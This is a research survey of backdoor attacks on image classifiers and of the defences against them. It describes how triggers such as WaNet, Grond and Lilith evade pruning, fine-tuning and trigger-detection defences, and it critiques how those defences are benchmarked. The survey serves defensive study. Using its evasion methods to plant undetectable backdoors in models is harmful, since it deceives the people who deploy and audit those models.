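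In one test, people tried to tell triggered pictures from clean ones. They misjudged 28% of the pictures with WaNet, compared with 7.4% for patches, 5.7% for blended triggers and 2.6% for SIG. WaNet was much harder to notice than the other triggers, but people still did better than random guessing, which would give an error rate of 50%.

BppAttack (2022) reduces the number of colour levels in a picture, a process called quantisation. The change to each pixel depends on its original value, so there is again no fixed pattern to recover. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues found that the trigger changed pixel values by at most about 5 of 255 levels, compared with 44 for WaNet. Both attacks need more poisoned data than a patch does. Tajalli and colleagues had to poison 2% of CIFAR-10 instead of 0.3%, and BppAttack's ASR was still only 69.5%.

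Any picture can be described as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine detail. A frequency trigger alters a few of these waves, which spreads a faint change over the whole image. Early triggers tended to leave accidental artefacts in this wave representation, and one group trained a detector to find them. The same group also built a low-frequency trigger, according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, compares six earlier methods for screening incoming pictures. Three, including STRIP, handled only triggers that are the same for every picture, and a fourth handled only triggers confined to one spot. The other two also covered sample-specific and invisible triggers, but both needed clean pictures, and one also needed access to the network's internals.

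### Defences that change the weights

Nguyen and Tran wrote that no existing method could recognise or mitigate WaNet. Xu and Koffas tested this and similar claims on 12 attacks. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with a 5% poisoning rate for each attack that poisons data, then applied nine defences that alter a trained network. Four prune neurons or channels and five rely on fine-tuning. Most used 500 clean images, but CLP, a pruning method, used none because it estimates each channel's sensitivity from the weights alone and removes the most sensitive channels.

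The table gives the ASR in per cent for seven attacks. The last column is for FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method that shrinks unusually large weights. Xu and Koffas designed Grond, the attack in the last row, in response to the other results.

| Attack | No defence | Average after pruning | Average after fine-tuning | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 33.9 | 29.8 | 2.8 |
| Blend | 100 | 39.7 | 62.0 | 1.7 |
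| Input-aware | 97.1 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| WaNet | 99.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| BppAttack | 99.9 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Narcissus | 99.6 | 84.5 | 64.2 | 24.0 |
| Grond | 98.0 | 91.7 | 93.4 | 80.1 |

The least visible attacks were among the easiest to remove. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data cut WaNet's attack success rate to 1.0%, but left Blend's at 99.6%. FT-SAM reduced the success rate of all 12 earlier attacks to 24% or less, while lowering clean accuracy by at most three points.

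Xu and Koffas looked for the reason in individual neurons. For each neuron $k$ they averaged how much its response $f^{(k)}$ changes when the trigger is added to a set $D$ of clean pictures:

$$\text{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\lVert f^{(k)}(x) - f^{(k)}(T(x))\big\rVert_2$$

In networks backdoored by the earlier attacks, a few neurons had far higher values than the rest. For each of ten attacks, Xu and Koffas found a threshold where removing every neuron above it eliminated the backdoor and preserved clean accuracy. A real defender can't compute these values without knowing the trigger, but pruning and fine-tuning can still affect the same neurons. Xu and Koffas suspect that a trigger that barely changes the picture must produce an especially strong response inside the network to work.

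Nguyen and Tran had found that pruning could not remove the input-aware backdoor, but Fine-Pruning cut its ASR to 1.2% in Xu and Koffas's tests. The results probably differ because Nguyen and Tran only pruned the network, while Xu and Koffas also fine-tuned it afterwards, as the full method requires.

The pattern was less clear on a harder task. Xu and Koffas repeated some of the tests with a different network on ImageNet200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes. The choice of defence mattered a great deal against WaNet. CLP, which had reduced WaNet's ASR to 2.1% on CIFAR-10, left it at 99.8% on ImageNet200, while FT-SAM still cut it to 0.7%. One earlier attack, AdvDoor, kept an ASR above 60% against all three defences tested.

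### Spreading the backdoor through the weights

Grond is designed to leave no small group of neurons for these defences to find. The attacker controls the training and distributes the finished network. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture that changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. As with Narcissus, the attacker computes the pattern on another network so that it resembles the target class, and the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels.

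After each pass through the training data, the attacker uses a measure derived from the CLP defence to find channels that have become unusually sensitive, then resets their weights to the layer's average. The network has to keep relearning the backdoor and ends up spreading it over many neurons. Resetting the weights was essential on InceptionNeXt, the network design used for ImageNet200. Without it, FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 2.4%, and with it the ASR stayed at 92.0%.

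On CIFAR-10, none of the nine defences reduced Grond's ASR below 76%, even when the attacker poisoned only 0.5% of the data. Xu and Koffas also trained 20 networks at each of three poisoning rates and tested them with five methods for detecting backdoored models. Neural Cleanse flagged 5 of the 20 at a poisoning rate of 5%, 2 at 1% and 1 at 0.5%. None of the other four methods flagged more than 5 networks at any rate.

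Another defence did find Grond's poisoned pictures. It trains a network on extra batches of clean pictures with random labels, which destroys the usual link between pictures and labels but leaves the link between trigger and target intact. It then flags any picture for which the network still predicts the label given in the training data. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the method found 2,499 of Grond's 2,500 poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 671 of the 47,500 clean ones. At 2.5%, it found only 115 of 1,250 poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 7,220 clean ones. It also requires the training data, which a buyer who receives only Grond's finished network would not have.

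### One trigger for training, others for use

A defender who recovers the trigger, from the training data or by inversion, can filter incoming pictures for it or train the network to ignore it. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) challenges the assumption that this is enough. Its attacker poisons the training data with one trigger, the anchor, and later activates the backdoor with a family of other triggers that never appeared in training. Earlier studies had mostly varied the size or opacity of a single trigger. *Lilith*'s attacker controls neither the training nor the design of the network, and works out the triggers on a surrogate network with separate data.

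The idea is easiest to follow in feature space. Let $c$ be the average feature list of pictures that carry the anchor, and suppose that at $c$ the target class leads every other class by a score of $\gamma$. Suppose also that no class's score changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. At a distance $d$ from $c$, the target's score can have fallen by at most $Ld$ and a rival's can have risen by at most $Ld$. The network therefore still returns the target class whenever

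$$d < \frac{\gamma}{2L}$$

The attacker first looks for an anchor with a large lead and tightly grouped features, then for other triggers whose features stay inside this region. These triggers can have different pixels from the anchor. Feng and colleagues do not calculate $L$ for their networks, and they must assume that the surrogate behaves enough like the victim's network. The inequality therefore explains the design but does not guarantee that the attack works.

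The tests of the attack covered five datasets and five network designs at three poisoning rates. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the new triggers had an average attack success rate (ASR) of at least 90% in all 25 combinations of dataset and network. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 and a 1% poisoning rate, the ASR was 99.5% for the anchor and 97.1% for the family.

However, the family contains only bounded variations on the anchor. When Feng and colleagues drew variations at random from the same range without checking their features, the ASR fell to 75.0%. Variations from outside that range reached only 10.1%. The result therefore does not show that a backdoor will respond to an arbitrary new trigger.

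Three recent detectors of triggered pictures did little better than chance against Lilith. Under STRIP, clean and triggered pictures had overlapping entropies, and Spectral Signatures separated clean from poisoned pictures poorly. Defences that reshape the network's features weakened the attack more than those that clean up the incoming picture, which is consistent with the attack's mechanism because all the triggers in the family lead to the same region of feature space. But reshaping the features often lowered accuracy on clean pictures more. By default, the attack also gives poisoned pictures false labels, which a defender with the training data could still look for.

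### Small traces in one space, large traces in another

Each of these papers uses its own set of defences and its own measure of how well the attack hides. In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues measured ten attacks under one protocol, using four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette) and three network designs (ResNet18, VGG16 and the transformer ViT-Small). Their main comparison covers 76 backdoored ResNet18 networks. For each network, they measured the traces the attack left in input, feature and parameter space. The table gives their summary.

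| Attack family | Attacks | Input space | Feature space | Parameter space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or blend | BadNets, Blend | Small to mixed | Large | Large |
| Imperceptible | WaNet, BppAttack | Small | Mixed | Mixed to large |
| Adaptive | Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend | Mixed | Small | Mixed |
| Clean-label | Narcissus, Grond | Large | Small to mixed | Small |
| Supply-chain | DFST, DFBA | Mixed | Large | Mixed to large |

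The adaptive attacks are designed to bring poisoned and clean pictures closer together in feature space. DFST uses a style filter as its trigger and requires the attacker to control training. DFBA inserts a backdoor into an already trained network by editing one channel in each layer.

No family had small traces in all three spaces. BppAttack changes pictures less than any other attack in the study, but on CIFAR-10 at 5% poison its silhouette score was 0.500, almost the same as for BadNets. Attacks within a family also differed. Tajalli and colleagues ranked the attacks within each dataset on a scale from 0 (smallest trace) to 1 (largest). In input space Narcissus averaged 0.89 and Grond 0.42, although the table lists both in a family with large traces. Grond was the most balanced attack, with 0.33 in feature space and 0.19 in parameter space. Two of Grond's developers also took part in this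 study, but its traces in the weights stayed small on two of three measures when it was retrained 14 times with different random seeds and target classes.

A small trace can also mean that the backdoor failed. The smallest trace in feature space was in an Adap-Patch network with an ASR of only 41.6%. When Tajalli and colleagues excluded the 15 networks with an ASR below 60%, the same attacks still had the smallest trace in each space, and none was smallest in all three. There is weaker evidence that attacks with small traces in the picture have larger ones in the weights. The average rank correlation was −0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.07, so there may be no such trade-off, and it is safer to conclude that the size of a trace in one space does little to predict its size in the others.

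Evading one defence therefore does not make an attack undetectable. WaNet passes Neural Cleanse because its trigger does not produce an unusually small mask norm. The mask norm does not measure the neurons WaNet depends on, and fine-tuning removes the backdoor by changing those neurons. Tajalli and colleagues ran ten defences and found that each one's results were most closely related to the traces an attack leaves in the space where that defence works. None of their measurements predicted the outcome for every defence.

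However, a defender cannot always find a trace that researchers can measure. All but one of the study's measurements require clean pictures and either the trigger or the poisoned training data, which a defender normally lacks. The exception estimates channel sensitivity from the weights alone, and its result varied by about 17% when the researchers retrained the same attack with new random seeds. A defender also cannot run every available detector and reject any network that fails one of them, because the detectors would reject too many clean networks. If five detectors each wrongly flag 5% of clean networks and their errors are independent, together they would reject 23% of clean networks.

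## Which attacks are defences tested on, and why the same ones?

WaNet, the input-aware attack and Narcissus were all public by 2022, and each violates an assumption behind the early defences. But researchers still test new defences most often on BadNets and Blend, both from 2017. Abad and colleagues found this in November 2025 by recording the attacks, datasets and networks used in 183 papers proposing defences.

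Abad and colleagues took 181 of their 183 papers from four security conferences and five AI conferences, covering 2018 to 2025. They added the other two, on STRIP and Fine-Pruning, from elsewhere because these defences are the second and third most popular baselines, which are older defences that researchers compare new ones with. Only 7 of the 181 conference papers are from before 2021, and 135 are from 2023 or later, so the figures mostly describe recent practice.

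### What researchers tested

Researchers typically tested a defence against one to five attacks, on three datasets and with one to three types of network, and usually compared it with five or six other defences. ResNets were the most common type of network, and CIFAR-10 was the most common dataset. Over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual poisoning rates were 1% and 5%. About 5% of papers tried 0.5%, which is higher than the 0.3% in the CIFAR-10 example.

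Only 9 of the 183 papers reported how well the attacks in their tests hide. Researchers who don't measure this can add attacks that don't make the test any broader. For instance, WaNet and BppAttack are both hard to see and, on CIFAR-10, easy to prune away, so a researcher who has tested a pruning defence on WaNet would probably learn little from testing it on BppAttack. An attack's reputation is not a reliable guide to how well it hides. Abad and colleagues cite Grond as an attack that hides in all three spaces, but Tajalli and colleagues later found that it hid only moderately well in the image.

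The count leaves out journals and all other conferences, where good defences also appear. It also includes defences for text, graphs and federated learning (in which many parties train one model together), so the figures are not specific to image classifiers, although images are the most common kind of data. Four of the ten people who made the count also developed Grond, which gives them some interest in persuading others to test newer attacks.

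### Two mistakes in the count

Abad and colleagues write that SIG, which adds stripes to pictures, is the most recent of the five most common attacks, and date it to 2021. But Barni, Kallas and Tondi introduced SIG in February 2019, in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption without label poisoning*, and tested it on handwritten digits and traffic signs. The wrong date probably comes from a wrong reference, because Abad and colleagues cite *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) for SIG. That paper is about detecting backdoors from the weights of a network's last layer. Correcting the date makes the list of attacks older, which strengthens Abad and colleagues' criticism.

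SIG, one of the top five attacks, is a clean-label attack, but they also claim that the vast majority of defences are tested only on dirty-label attacks. Both statements can be true if few papers use even the fourth or fifth most common attack, which would mean that use falls steeply after BadNets and Blend.

The second mistake concerns the datasets. The introduction gives the 73% as the share of defences tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but the conclusion gives it as the share tested *only* on them. A defence tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K would count towards the first figure but not the second. The introduction's version is more credible, because Abad and colleagues also found that most defences were tested on three datasets, at least one of which must be something other than MNIST or CIFAR-10.

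### Attacks that did not exist and attacks that researchers left out

Some omissions from a defence paper's tests are unavoidable because the attack had not been invented yet. Wang and colleagues published Neural Cleanse more than a year before the input-aware attack appeared, so they could not have tested against it. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives another example. At the time, it was unknown whether STRIP worked against ABE, a newer attack that trains a network to give triggered and clean pictures similar features. To find out, someone has to run the old defence on the new attack. Designers can anticipate some new attacks by attacking their own defence before they publish it, and about 58% of the 183 papers consider such an adaptive attacker.

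The avoidable gap consists of attacks that were already public when the researchers ran their tests. WaNet came out in February 2021, and 159 of the 181 conference papers date from 2022 or later, so nearly all of these researchers could have included it.

The count does not measure this gap directly. A ranking over all years favours old attacks, because BadNets could appear in all 181 papers, whereas an attack from early 2024 could appear in at most 84. This bias is small for attacks from 2021 but large for the newest ones. BadNets and Blend can also top the ranking even if many papers test them alongside recent attacks. Abad and colleagues report that only a small fraction of defences are tested on recent attacks, but they give no figure. A fairer measure would be the share of papers that test at least one attack from the two years before publication. Abad and colleagues recorded each paper's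 publication year and the names of its attacks, so this share could be calculated from their data.

People who design attacks also leave gaps in their testing. Xu and Koffas observe that most designers build an attack to resist one type of defence and have barely tested recent attacks against defences that examine or change the model's weights. The five most common baseline defences are also old, with the newest, Anti-Backdoor Learning, dating from 2021. If designers of attacks and defences mostly test against each other's older work, few people test new attacks against new defences. Xu and Koffas's comparison of 12 attacks and 17 defences is an exception.

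### Why the same attacks recur

Abad and colleagues counted what researchers did but did not ask them why, so any explanation is partly inference. Researchers probably use the same attacks mainly so that they can compare results. To show that a new defence is better than Neural Cleanse or Anti-Backdoor Learning, a designer needs an attack on which both have results, and BadNets is the obvious choice. *BackdoorBench* gives this reason for including old methods. It treats a classic method as the baseline and a recent one as the state of the art, and measures progress by the difference between them. Designers of individual defences probably think the same way, and reviewers would probably ask for BadNets if it were missing. But this explains only why researchers include BadNets and Blend, not why they leave out later attacks.

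Ready-made code is another likely cause. Before TrojanZoo, one of the few toolkits that covered backdoors had three attacks and three defences. By 2022, TrojanZoo offered 8 attacks and 14 defences for image classification, together with the datasets and networks to run them on. BackdoorBench began with 8 attacks and 9 defences and had grown to 20 attacks and 32 defences by July 2024. Its developers chose classic methods and recent ones from leading venues, provided they were easy to implement and reproduce. They left out methods with many steps, many settings to adjust or results that vary from run to run. This is direct evidence that ease of use affects which attacks enter a benchmark, which favours an attack like BadNets that needs only a patch and a changed label.

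Even so, convenience doesn't explain the whole pattern. BadNets was already a standard test in 2019, before either benchmark existed. Code for a broader test has also been available for years. BackdoorBench includes WaNet, BppAttack, the input-aware attack and one of the adaptive attacks, as well as BadNets and Blend.

Some newer attacks are also less dependable. When Abad and colleagues ran Narcissus without any defence, its ASR was below 2% on both MNIST and ImageNet-1K, compared with at least 79% for BadNets. Part of the difficulty on ImageNet-1K is that a clean-label attacker can poison only images from the target class, which makes up just 0.1% of the dataset on average. Researchers learn nothing about a defence by testing it against an attack that already fails, so BadNets may be popular partly because it works almost everywhere, though no one has shown that this affects which attacks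 researchers choose.

Researchers may also leave out an attack because it falls outside their threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker and the defender can do. Pang and colleagues say they excluded some defences for this reason. They assumed that the defender receives a network from someone else, so they left out methods that clean the training data. They kept Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures only by using them to screen incoming pictures instead. Similarly, a study of defenders who train their own networks could leave out 8 of BackdoorBench's 20 attacks, including WaNet and the input-aware attack, because the attacker controls the training in those attacks.

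This is a good reason for some papers but not for most. Most of the defences in the count work after training and examine a finished network, which is what an attacker who controls the training hands over. A designer can also define the threat model too narrowly, to suit the defence. Xu and Koffas list the assumptions of the 17 defences they tested, and both Neural Cleanse and Tabor, a later method of the same kind, rule out triggers that change from picture to picture. If the designer of such a defence therefore leaves out sample-specific triggers, the tests will not measure how much protection is lost when the assumption fails.

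Abad and colleagues also blame pressure to publish quickly, which they think leads researchers to run too few experiments. As evidence, they cite the growth in papers on defences at the nine conferences, from 3 in 2020 to 51 in 2023. The explanation is plausible, but a field could grow this fast and still test its methods well, so the link to the choice of attacks remains a guess. BackdoorBench similarly suggests that new methods appear too fast for anyone to compare them all, but it lists this only as a possible reason for limited testing, along with differing threat models and the difficulty of reproducing earlier work.

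### What one more attack costs

The cost of computing is the one cause that can be estimated. For their own experiments, Abad and colleagues used 15 defences, 4 poisoning rates, 4 networks and 3 datasets. (Their abstract gives 16 defences, probably because one row of their 15-row table holds two.) They completed 2,798 runs in slightly more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half per run. Adding one attack to the full set of combinations would therefore take

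$$15\times 4\times 4\times 3 = 720 \text{ runs}, \qquad 720\times\frac{170}{2798}\approx 44 \text{ days}$$

The true computing time is probably higher. The 170 days leave out preparation, mistakes, runs that hit a time limit (some after 24 hours), and all runs of Neural Cleanse and Unicorn, another trigger-inversion method. The reported runs took about 78% of the computing credits available, and the whole study used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. With the same overhead, testing one more attack would take about 56 days instead of 44. But these are days of machine time, so a laboratory with ten machines could finish 44 days of work in less than a week.

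The same average gives a rough price for tests of other sizes.

| Test for one added attack | Runs | Days of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 defences, 1 poisoning rate, 2 networks, 3 datasets | 36 | 2.2 |
| 1 defence, 4 poisoning rates, 4 networks, 3 datasets | 48 | 2.9 |
| 15 defences, 4 poisoning rates, 4 networks, 3 datasets | 720 | 44 |
| The same 720 combinations, each run ten times | 7,200 | 437 |

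The first row is close to an ordinary paper's comparison of a new defence with five older ones. At that scale, adding one more attack takes about two days of computing, which most research groups could manage. Computing time is therefore a weak explanation for why a particular paper leaves out WaNet, though it is a good one for why nobody tests every defence against every attack under every condition. Experiments that rely on ImageNet-1K would take longer than the average, and the estimate does not include the time people spend getting someone else's code to work.

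The computation needed rises quickly as testing becomes more thorough. BackdoorBench tested 12 attacks against 16 defences, with 5 poisoning rates, 4 networks and 4 datasets. Each extra attack would add up to 1,280 runs to that design. BackdoorBench had code for 20 attacks but left 8 out of the main comparison. Researchers also have little information for planning such work, because only about 5% of the defence papers in the count report how long their method takes to run.

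### The case for a fixed set

One good reason to keep some attacks the same from paper to paper is that it makes results easier to compare. Pang and colleagues point out that the papers introducing TrojanNN and Latent Backdoor tested them with different triggers, datasets and networks, so the published results didn't show which was stronger. They ran both attacks and BadNets on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 trigger at 80% transparency. The attack success rate was 100% for Latent Backdoor, 91.5% for TrojanNN and 72.4% for BadNets.

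Two defences tested against an attack with the same name may not have comparable results, because the attack's settings can greatly change its ASR. On a ten-class version of ImageNet, Pang and colleagues measured an ASR of 90.0% for BadNets with an opaque 3×3 patch. With a 7×7 patch at 80% transparency, the ASR was 11.4%, about what random guessing would give. Papers may also report different measurements. About 65% of the defence papers at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences give the ASR, but fewer than half at either kind of conference give clean accuracy. Without clean accuracy, readers can't tell whether a defence achieved a low ASR by ruining the network.

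The shared benchmark BackdoorBench lets researchers download the poisoned data and backdoored networks from its experiments, so two groups can test their defences on exactly the same network. This removes one source of random variation, because the attack success rate (ASR) can vary a lot with which training images the attacker poisons, especially at low poisoning rates.

Old attacks are also not always easy ones. To compare defences, BackdoorBench uses a score called the defence effectiveness rate (DER), which rewards a fall in the ASR and penalises a fall in clean accuracy (CA):

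$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{CA}})+1}{2}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the value before the defence minus the value after it. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that reduces the ASR from 100% to 0% without harming clean accuracy scores 1. Most defences scored well against BadNets. Most scored poorly against Blend on all four datasets, and the developers concluded that Blend is still a strong test.

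*TARE* (October 2026) provides similar evidence. It compares eight defences from BackdoorBench by how much they harm a backdoored network and one that was never poisoned. With BadNets, some defences ranked differently on the two networks. With Blend, three of the eight defences failed to clear the backdoor in any run, which left too few cases to confirm the result, so the paper claims the change in ranking only for BadNets. Even two attacks from 2017 can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same defences.

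Abad and colleagues recommend testing defences on both simple and difficult attacks, because a defence that stops a sophisticated attack may not stop a simple one. Researchers tend to assume that it will, but one defence in the experiments left BadNets, a simple attack, with an ASR of 93.8%.

Designers know a fixed set of attacks in advance, so they can adjust a defence until it handles BadNets and Blend. The published result then does not show how well the defence would work against other attacks. Abad and colleagues warn that defences may be overfitted in this way to the usual attacks, datasets and networks. Organisers can prevent this by keeping the test attacks secret, as the TrojAI programme did, but then researchers cannot easily study why a defence failed.

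### Different attacks and shared results

Abad and colleagues recommend testing defences on a wider variety of attacks, not necessarily a larger number. They recommend including both established and recent attacks, and in particular attacks that hide in different places. A researcher with a post-training defence could use BadNets as the common baseline, WaNet for a hard-to-see trigger, Adap-Blend for poisoned pictures that resemble clean ones in feature space, and Grond for a backdoor spread through the weights. Someone who trains their own network could replace WaNet and Grond, which require control of the training, with a clean-label attack such as Narcissus. Either set fits within the one to five attacks researchers already use, so a more varied test need not take more computing.

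Abad and colleagues also propose a public list of baseline results that every paper would report. At present, each group has to rerun older defences to compare its own with them. With shared results for 15 defences, the designer of a new defence would need only 48 runs for each attack, or about three days of computing instead of 44. BackdoorBench already publishes a leaderboard of its results, but Abad and colleagues want a list that the research community maintains and agrees to use. They acknowledge that this would take extra work.

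Such a list could also make the present problem worse if nobody adds new attacks, because researchers would have one more reason to keep using the old ones. It is unclear who would pay for the 720 runs each new attack requires. Stored results would also preserve any unfairness in the original runs. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, which they consider the only fair choice, but they admit that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. A new defence with carefully tuned settings would then beat them easily.

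## Do results hold when the attack, data or model changes?

Early re-tests found that defences could fail without any new kind of trigger. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) compared four defences on nine backdoored networks and identified three common weaknesses: designers tried too few training settings, assumed too much about the trigger and its effect, and did not consider an attacker who knows the defence. Garg had helped develop Fine-Pruning, which had removed a backdoor triggered by sunglasses from a face-recognition network. When he and Veldanda trained a network with the same trigger but different settings, Fine-Pruning lowered the ASR only from nearly 100% to 96%, because clean pictures now activated the backdoor neurons too. STRIP had detected every triggered picture in its designers' tests on German traffic signs. In the re-test, which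 used the same dataset with a Post-it note as the trigger, it detected none.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, used only small, fixed patches, which the defences they tested should handle. They showed that Neural Cleanse can never flag a network with two classes. If the two mask norms are $a$ and $b$, with $a<b$, the median lies halfway between them and both norms are equally far from it. The MAD is therefore the same distance, and the index is always

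$$\frac{(b-a)/2}{1.4826\times (b-a)/2}\approx 0.67$$

Neural Cleanse uses a threshold of 2, so every two-class network passes. Qiu and colleagues also trained a clean and a backdoored version of four large networks on each of two datasets. Neural Cleanse classified both versions correctly in only one of the eight cases. It flagged both versions in two cases and neither in the other five.

Qiu and colleagues tested two other detectors. ABS, which looks for single neurons that can force the target label, missed backdoors planted at a poisoning rate of 11%, although the ASR was above 99%. It also missed backdoors whose attacker had kept the weights close to those of a clean network, but that is a special attack, not an ordinary change of conditions. MNTD, a classifier trained to recognise backdoored networks, had an AUC of 96% on CIFAR-10. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a backdoored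 network a higher score than a clean one, so 50% is guessing. MNTD's AUC fell to about 50% when the clean test networks were trained for eight passes through the data instead of four, so it seems to have been measuring how thoroughly a network was trained.

### Testing the attacks first

Abad and colleagues ran much broader experiments, with three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K) and four networks. ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring regions. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. The team used poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and also ran the defences on unpoisoned data.

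The study tested 16 defences with public code, chosen to cover different stages and types of defence, with a preference for recent ones. Each defence ran with its default settings. The five attacks were BadNets, Blend, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor. AdvDoor's trigger is a single adversarial pattern that misleads a network on most pictures.

The table gives the ASR without any defence, in per cent, averaged over the four networks.

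| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Blend | 100.0 | 59.3 | 88.1 |
| WaNet | 77.5 | 43.2 | 53.5 |
| AdvDoor | 4.0 | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Narcissus | 0.1 | 68.7 | 0.9 |

AdvDoor and Narcissus barely worked on MNIST and ImageNet-1K, so all five attacks can be compared only on CIFAR-100. Even there, an attack success rate of 30% after a defence would be a large improvement for BadNets but a small one for WaNet, which had a much lower success rate before the defence.

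### A different trigger on the same data

On CIFAR-100, results depended heavily on the attack. The best came from NAD, which fine-tunes a network using a cleaned copy of it as a guide, and PDB, which plants the defender's own backdoor during training to counteract the attacker's. Both cut the ASR to 1% or less for patch and blended triggers, with clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. The Narcissus attack, however, evaded defences that inspect pixels or weights. Trap and Replace, which tries to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces, gave the most usable result against Narcissus, with an ASR of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%. The undefended networks had a clean accuracy of roughly 80%.

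This comparison used the same datasets, networks and default settings throughout, so the difference most likely comes from the attack. Narcissus is probably not the only attack that still worked after the defences were applied. It is a clean-label attack and cannot exceed a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-100, so the results at 5% and 20% do not include it. NAD and PDB still left an average ASR of between 20% and 25% at those rates. If they almost eliminated patch and blended triggers, WaNet, AdvDoor or both must account for most of the remaining ASR.

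Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, and AIBD also achieved a low ASR against Narcissus, but they did so by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. The trigger can't be the cause, because clean accuracy was also very low on CIFAR-100 data with no poison, at 3.6% after AIBD and 12.6% after Metasift. Abad and colleagues point out the low accuracy under attack, but present it as a trade-off for stopping a hard trigger.

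Newer attacks are not always harder to stop. Incompatibility Clustering, a 2023 defence that cleans the data before training, left BadNets, the oldest attack in the test, with an ASR of 93.8%. The defence's designers almost certainly anticipated a patch trigger, so the failure is more likely due to the dataset, the poisoning rate or the default settings.

### The same trigger on larger data

Most of the defences failed on ImageNet-1K, regardless of the trigger. Three, including PDB, did not finish within ten hours. The table gives the average results for the other ten, in per cent.

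| Defence | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100, no poison | Clean accuracy, ImageNet-1K, no poison | Clean accuracy, ImageNet-1K, 1% poison | ASR, ImageNet-1K, 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 12.6 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 0.2 |
| BadExpert | 82.4 | 78.7 | 76.8 | 57.3 |
| CBD | 44.1 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 27.8 |
| Scale-Up | 62.4 | 20.2 | 19.6 | 84.7 |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1 | 0.1 | 16.0 | 84.6 |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3 | 14.7 | 14.6 | 2.9 |
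| I-BAU | 39.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 79.9 | 69.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| NAD | 68.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Reback | 28.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 57.1 |

With no attack or defence, the four networks averaged 79.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69.4% on ImageNet-1K. Metasift was the only defence that combined normal accuracy with a low attack success rate on ImageNet-1K. BadExpert preserved accuracy, but the backdoor still worked more than half the time. Most of the other defences severely reduced accuracy.

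The columns for unpoisoned data separate the effect of scale from the effect of the trigger. NAD reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K to 0.1% when there was no backdoor to remove, so the trigger cannot explain the drop. A network that gives every picture the same label would also have 0.1% accuracy on a dataset with 1,000 classes. Its ASR would be 100% if that label were the target class and 0% otherwise, which probably explains why NAD's average ASR was 50.0%, even on unpoisoned data. Anti-Backdoor Learning preserved accuracy on unpoisoned data but destroyed it when the data was poisoned, so its failure did depend on the attack.

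Metasift's success also did not carry over to CIFAR-100, where the same default settings severely damaged the networks and still left an average attack success rate of 68.3% at a poisoning rate of 20%. On ImageNet-1K, Metasift was tested only against BadNets, Blend and WaNet, because the clean-label attacks AdvDoor and Narcissus did not work there. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Metasift would stop a clean-label attack on a large dataset.

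*BackdoorBench* found a similar decline on a smaller scale. Most defences had much lower DER scores on Tiny ImageNet, with 100,000 training pictures in 200 classes, than on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs. Triggered pictures also got their correct label back least often on Tiny ImageNet after a defence, which the developers attribute to the number of classes. That can only be part of the reason, since a ResNet trained normally on Tiny ImageNet labels 57.8% of clean pictures correctly, and a defence is unlikely to do better than that on triggered ones.

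### What a poisoning rate means on different datasets

Abad and colleagues conclude that defences become less robust as the poisoning rate rises, but their CIFAR-100 results support this for only some defences. When the rate increased from 0.5% to 20%, the average ASR rose from 41.4% to 95.3% after Spectral Signatures, stayed at about 25% after I-BAU, and fell from 26.7% to 17.5% after Trap and Replace.

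These averages are hard to interpret because the set of attacks they cover changes with the poisoning rate. NAD's average ASR fell from 33.2% at 1% poison to 20.5% at 5%, and PDB's fell from 36.7% to 22.0%, probably because the 5% average leaves out Narcissus. Even without a defence, attacks tend to be stronger at higher poisoning rates, so a rise in ASR does not necessarily mean that the defence has become weaker.

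Results also depend on the number of classes, because the same poisoning rate puts a larger share of poison in the target class when there are more classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a dirty-label attacker adds 500 stamped pictures to the target class, which then make up about half of it. At 20%, the attacker adds 10,000, leaving the real pictures a small minority. Spectral Signatures is designed to remove a small group of outliers, so at that rate it may well delete the real pictures instead. On ImageNet-1K, even a rate of 0.5% is enough for the poison to outnumber the real pictures in the target class by about five to one. When a defence seems not to scale to such datasets, part of the reason may therefore be that the same nominal rate is a much heavier attack on one class.

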